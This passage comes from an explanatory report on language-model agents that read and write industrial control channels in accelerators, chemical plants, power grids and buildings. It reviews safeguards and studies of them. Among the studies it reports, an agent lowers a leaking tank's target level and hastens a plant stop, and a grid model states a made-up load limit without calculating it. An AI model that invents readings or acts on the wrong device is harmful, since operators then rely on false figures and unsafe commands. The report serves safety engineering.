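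For unusual work, a facility could use a separate allowlist for each task. If an operator selects sector 3 on a diagram of the ring, a program can permit writes only to that sector's correctors, so a mistaken write to sector 4 fails. The operator has to make the selection, because if the agent fills in the allowlist from its own wrong lookup, the list will permit the sector 4 corrector and block the right one.

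Simulation can help if it uses the facility's real channel names and a model of the beam. The operator would see the simulated beam shift in the wrong pattern before any real equipment moved. Osprey's built-in mock mode is much simpler and accepts any channel name, even `ANY:MADE:UP:NAME`. A script with invented names could pass there, so passing shows only that the code works.

For long scans, it would help to check the beam after each step, not only at the end. If the first small change doesn't have the expected effect, the program can stop before making the other 59. This check requires a prediction, which may not exist when the experiment is meant to find out what happens.

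Locks are meant to stop two people or programs from adjusting the same equipment at once, which is a different problem from writing to the wrong channel. Du and colleagues recommend a common lock for agents, operator screens and scripts. It should record who holds it, expire safely if the holder fails, and let an operator take control. The queue at APS beamlines isn't enough, because commands can bypass it. On accelerators, Osprey doesn't yet resolve conflicts between agents, but this hasn't caused practical problems so far because agents there are allowed to write so little.

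A lock could also block a write to the wrong channel if the operator chooses what to lock. An agent that holds the lock for sector 3 couldn't write to sector 4. Like the allowlist, the lock fails if the agent requests it with the same wrong identifier it uses for the write.

A lost reply can lead an agent to make the same change twice. If the agent sends "increase by 0.5 amperes" and gets no answer, the magnet's current may still have increased, and a retry would then bring the total increase to a full ampere. Sending the absolute value, as in Osprey's example, avoids this because writing 1.7 twice has the same effect as writing it once. Du and colleagues advise checking whether the first command went through before sending another.

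Rollback, which restores the previous values after a mistake, requires a record of what the agent actually changed. Suppose the agent means to raise the sector 3 corrector by 0.5 amperes but writes to a different corrector. If the log contains only the intended change, an operator who tries to undo it will lower the sector 3 magnet, and both correctors will then be wrong. Even with the right record, restoring a magnet's current may not restore its field exactly, because the field of an iron magnet depends partly on its earlier currents. Operators may have to cycle the magnet through its range to get the old field back.

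## Do the findings hold for factories, power grids and buildings?

The kinds of error found at accelerators also occur elsewhere, but the error rates may differ. In tests on factory equipment and power-grid questions, language models also did better with a facility's records than from memory, but they still picked the wrong device when two seemed to fit. The accelerator scores of 90 to 97 percent can't be used to predict accuracy in these industries, because the names, records and staffing differ too much. No published test appears to show how often an assistant reads or sets the wrong channel in a full-size chemical plant, a grid control room or an office building.

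### What changes outside an accelerator

These are typical conditions, and individual sites differ:

| | Accelerator | Chemical plant or factory | Power grid | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Local abbreviations, often decades old | Equipment tags such as `PCV-101`, or bare register numbers | Names or numbers for lines, switches and substations | Labels that each installer chose |
| Machine-readable model | A middle layer at most synchrotrons | Engineering drawings, often only for human readers | A network model for calculating power flows | Sometimes a model in a standard vocabulary |
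| Time until a mistake does harm | Often well under a second for the beam | Minutes to hours | Seconds or less for some faults, longer for an overloaded line | Usually minutes to hours |
| People on duty | Operators, with specialists on call | Operators, often day and night | Operators, day and night | Often nobody at night |
| Independent protection | Machine protection and radiation interlocks | Safety instrumented systems | Protective relays | Boiler cut-outs and fire systems |

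Tags in process plants are more regular than names at the ALS. Engineers build them from standard letter codes, so `PCV-101` is a pressure control valve and `PT-101` is a pressure transmitter. This makes the tags easier for a model to read, but also easier to guess. Many plants have a `P-101A`, so if a model makes up that tag, it may well belong to a real pump. The pump beside it, `P-101B`, is often its spare.

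A factory that relies on Modbus register numbers needs good records even more than an accelerator does, because reading a made-up number often returns a value.

The most useful record in a process plant is the piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of its pipes, valves, pumps and sensors and how they connect. Software that can read the diagram can check whether a valve feeds a particular tank, which a list of channel names can't show. According to *FacProcessTwin*, however, most plants don't maintain these diagrams in machine-readable form.

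### Checking proposals against the plant drawing

*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) describes the Autonomous Action Execution framework, a four-layer design that depends on these drawings. The language model works only in the monitoring layer, where it can observe the plant and propose actions. Programs with fixed rules make the safety-critical decisions in the verification and execution layers.

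Other software first turns the plant's current state, recent measurements, diagrams and operating procedures into text for the model. The model has read-only access, but the system as a whole does not, because the model's proposals can become commands if they pass verification.

The verification program treats the diagram as a network and follows the connections from the device in the proposal. It makes four checks, shown here with hypothetical proposals that would fail:

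| Check | Proposal that fails |
|---|---|
| The tag exists | Open `TV-109`, which isn't in the drawing |
| The device can act | Open `TT-101`, which is a temperature sensor |
| The fail state is consistent | Count on a valve to close when it loses power, although the drawing marks it as one that opens |
| The downstream effects are acceptable | Close a valve that also supplies cooling water to a second reactor |

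The program also has a list of forbidden actions for each scenario.

Schall tested the framework on five synthetic scenarios. Three came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark since 1993. The other two were a reactor and a dryer. In a test with 43 specially written proposals, the checks caught every error of the kinds they cover. In another test, with 50 language-model runs, the models proposed unsafe actions in 10 to 70 percent of runs, and the checks again caught every invalid proposal of the kinds they cover.

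The 70 percent figure is a strong argument against letting a model act unchecked. The checks' perfect score is less informative, because a program that looks up tags in a list will always detect a missing one. The score shows that the checks work as written, but not that they cover every dangerous proposal. It also leaves out good proposals that the checks reject, so a program that rejected everything would score 100 percent too.

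The program could still accept a wrong but valid device. Suppose reactor 1 is overheating and the model proposes opening the cooling valve on reactor 2. The tag exists, the valve can move, and extra cooling may do no harm there. To catch the error, the program would have to check whether the valve is on the overheating reactor. A good drawing has the information needed for that check, which is an advantage over the ALS's channel list, but an outdated drawing would cause the same trouble as an outdated channel database.

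### A valid command that stopped the plant sooner

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested what happens after a command passes the basic checks. Its simulated plant made acetone in a reactor and purified it in a distillation column. Agents could change setpoints and the feed rate, start spare pumps and request a few other operations. They couldn't alter or bypass the plant's 11 independent safety functions. A program rejected any command with an unknown target or a setpoint outside its permitted range.

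The researchers then compared five ways of handling the commands that remained. One sent them straight to the plant, another had the same language model review them in a second call, and a third simulated the next 30 minutes with an exact copy of the plant model. The last two applied rules from *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), one with a simulation and one without. The rules check whether the agent has trustworthy evidence, authority and a suitable procedure for each action.

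Without an agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. The table shows the number of stops with two of the four models. GPT-5 nano appears twice because the researchers also varied how often it could act and how it diagnosed faults:

| Extra check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano, decisions after new events | Llama 3.2 3B, decisions after new events |
|---|---|---|---|
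| None | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by the same model | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Each scenario ran only once per combination, so a difference of one or two stops means little. The rules also changed how the agent planned and wrote its proposals, which may explain part of the improvement. But the results give little support for using a second call to the same model as a safeguard, since the second call did not change the number of stops for the other two models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. As with two channel finders that share a model, the second call may repeat the first call's mistake.

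In one scenario, a tank, the reflux drum, was leaking. An agent running without an extra check lowered the tank's target level, so the controller drew out even more liquid. The safety system stopped the plant about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without an agent. The command changed a real setting to a permitted value, so checks like Osprey's allowlist and limits would have passed it.

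The safety functions used the simulated plant's true state, so a false pressure reading in the control system didn't affect them. But the researchers assumed that every stop would cost $20,000. *Safety System Complexity* (2026) reports that safety systems have reduced incidents in process plants, but that unnecessary trips have increased and catastrophic accidents still happen.

Chemical plant operators often have more time to respond than accelerator operators do, but it can still be too little for a slow agent. After a reflux pump failed, the simulated plant stopped within about seven minutes. Mistral 7B with the simulation check averaged 405 seconds per decision, or nearly seven minutes, and in a separate test the monitoring software needed up to two minutes to confirm this kind of fault. The agent succeeded in some scenarios partly because the researchers paused the simulated plant while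 the agent worked. GPT-5 nano with the rules averaged 28 seconds in the event-driven version.

Misra and colleagues also define three levels of authority. An advisory system can only recommend, a supervised one can propose limited actions for human approval, and a constrained autonomous one can propose actions within a fixed range. Poor sensor data can reduce an agent's authority, but the agent can't gain authority by claiming to need it. This is close to the accelerator laboratories' approach. The rules still need testing at each plant. When Vyas and Mercangöz submitted one deliberately inadmissible proposal for each of the 20 scenarios, the rules blocked 12 of the 20.

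### Four parameters and nineteen tags

Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, used OPC UA to connect five language models to a Siemens controller with four parameters: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. The prompt contained each parameter's name and identifier. The models had one tool for reading a value, one for writing a value and one for changing a value by a given amount.

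Each model received 50 commands, such as "Raise motorspeed by 30". The GPT-5 models carried out 96 to 98 percent correctly, compared with 90 percent for two models with downloadable weights. The commands called for 115 changes per model, and none of the errors listed in the paper involved the wrong parameter. Most of the listed errors were sign errors, such as when GPT-5 raised the motor speed by 10 after the user asked to reduce it by 10.

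This is encouraging, but the models had only four identifiers to choose from. The test shows that a model can reliably copy a short identifier from its prompt, as Santa Barbara's 300-channel dictionary also suggests, but not how well it would choose among thousands of similar tags.

The test also supports the advice to send absolute values. In one command, Qwen3 32B ran both of its tools twice. Each call added 20 to the motor speed, so it rose by 40 instead of 20. Writing "Done" twice to the text field did no harm.

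Hofmann and colleagues then moved the system to a real spray-coating machine, where it could start whole operations. Every operation on this machine starts through a single text variable, into which the agent writes "Apply Coating" or "Wipe Nozzle". A list of permitted channels can't allow wiping the nozzle but forbid coating, so a program would also have to check the text. Each setting's maximum and minimum are also variables, so the agent should be able to write only to the input. Otherwise, it might raise its own limit.

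*FacProcessTwin* comes closest to measuring wrong channels in a factory. Its software reads a food manufacturer's written procedures, builds a diagram of each production process and attaches live OPC UA tags to the steps. The test covered 16 processes and two servers with a total of 19 tags.

In 20 cases, two tags were candidates for the same step. A version that never asked for help chose the wrong tag in 15 of them. One such choice was between two temperature tags for a sterilizer, where a wrong reading could affect food safety. The normal version asked the operator in all 20 cases, so it made no wrong choices on its own. It averaged two questions per process.

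The 75 percent error rate applies only to ambiguous tags. The same choices recur across processes, so the test contains fewer than 20 independent problems. On the clear cases, the version that asked for help was about as accurate (90.0 percent) as the one that didn't (89.4 percent). This supports asking the operator when several channels fit, but the experiment didn't measure whether operators answer correctly.

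The software also missed an ambiguity in the written procedures, which didn't identify the right cooker. It attached all 92 required tags correctly, but added 32 from a second cooker that those processes didn't use. The extra tags were all real cooker readings, and the software's check compared tags with process steps, not with individual machines. A stronger model couldn't have identified the right cooker from those documents, just as it couldn't work out an undocumented abbreviation at the ALS.

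### Bus numbers and power lines

*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten language models, without tools, on 200 questions about power systems. Forty of the questions were about how parts of a power network connect. The models got 30 percent of these right on average, and GPT-5.4 did best with 28 of 40.

With verified connection data, GPT-5.4's score rose to 39 of 40, and none of its correct answers became wrong. Most of the improvement came on standard test networks that the model otherwise had to remember. Its score on those rose from 19 to 29 out of 30. These networks are public, whereas a utility's own grid is less likely to appear in training data, so relying on memory there would probably work even worse.

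This is good evidence that looking things up also helps with power grids. But the questions were about connections rather than channel identifiers, so the score of 39 out of 40 doesn't measure channel finding. A 95 percent confidence interval for that score is 87 to 99.6 percent.

The benchmark also includes unanswerable questions, which the accelerator tests leave out. The ten models, whose prompts didn't encourage them to refuse, handled 41 percent of the 21 unanswerable questions correctly, compared with 78 percent of the 19 answerable ones. A channel finder tested only on answerable requests could therefore look much safer than it is.

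Models also invent readings in this field. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that assesses new connections to a grid. When asked how much load one bus in a test network could take, the model answered about 127 megawatts without running the calculation. The verified limit was 3.9 megawatts. The developers added instructions against made-up values, a program that recognizes such questions before the model answers, and a check for answers given without a tool call.

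Some grid agents can also operate equipment, at least in simulation. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which can switch lines, adjust generators and cut customers' load. Its developers tested it on 39 failure scenarios in networks of 14, 30 and 57 buses. In one example, it disconnects line 2 and then finds excessive voltages at buses 5 and 7.

Plain numbers give little protection against a slip, because a wrong number, such as line 3, probably refers to a real line too. The voltages of 1.07 and 1.09 times the normal level match the standard settings for buses 6 and 8 in the published 14-bus network, so the software is probably counting from 0 while the published diagram counts from 1. The same mismatch can occur in Modbus. An operator who looked up the software's bus 5 in the diagram would find the wrong bus.

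GridDebugAgent can save a copy of the simulated network before it changes anything, but a real grid can't be restored from a copy. By the time an operator reconnects a line, customers may already have lost power. Protective relays disconnect equipment during faults such as short circuits, but they can't detect that an operator switched line 2 when the intended line was line 3.

### Sensors in buildings

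Labels for sensors and controls in buildings vary by manufacturer and site. Brick, an open vocabulary for buildings, gives each sensor or control a standard class, such as `Discharge_Air_Temperature_Sensor`. Software can then use the same query in different buildings, much as the shared ontology let it do at the ALS and Jefferson Lab.

*Brick-DICL* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to assign Brick classes to labels in two buildings. For each label, the software finds 15 similar examples with known classes, and a model makes a first guess. The software uses this guess to select 20 of Brick's 936 classes, which the model narrows to five and then three. Several models do this separately, and a person reviews cases where they disagree. The method was more accurate than all eight alternatives in both buildings.

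The scoring was too generous to show whether the models can choose the right channel to read. Qian and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it named the direct parent of the right class. An answer of "air temperature sensor" could therefore count without specifying whether the sensor measures air entering or leaving a room. The models can also agree on a wrong class, and then nobody reviews it.

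An assistant can't identify a sensor from its class alone, because every room may have a sensor of that class. It also needs to know which room or machine each sensor belongs to. According to *Automated Brick Schema Knowledge Graph Completion Across Buildings* (2026), people still enter these relationships by hand for each new building.

*Which Buildings Are Artificial Intelligence-Ready?* (2026) examined 44 published Brick models of real buildings and found that 36 linked at least one sensor or control to recorded data. In the other eight, an assistant could find a sensor in the model but would have no link to its readings. None of these studies measured how often an assistant answers a question with data from the wrong room.

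Human approval also works less well in buildings. If an agent proposes a heating change at 3 a.m., nobody may be available to approve it. A wrong temperature in an office usually does little harm before morning, but in a hospital or laboratory it could ruin medicines or samples. An agent there could stay read-only at night and leave control to the building's existing schedule.

### What one vendor describes

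Companies already offer assistants for industrial plants. One is Orbital, a product from Applied Computing. *Grounded Multi-Agent Systems for Decision Support in Industrial Operations* (Tukra, 2026), the vendor's own account, describes it as supporting decisions by combining live process data with engineering knowledge and operators' ways of working.

A product that uses live data implies some form of read access. "Decision support" suggests that people carry out the actions, but the software's account may still be able to write. A plant considering such a product should ask which channels the account can read, whether it has any write permission, and whether the plant or the vendor enforces the limit. It should also ask how often the product names the wrong channel when used with the plant's own tags. No vendor of a plant assistant appears to have published that figure.
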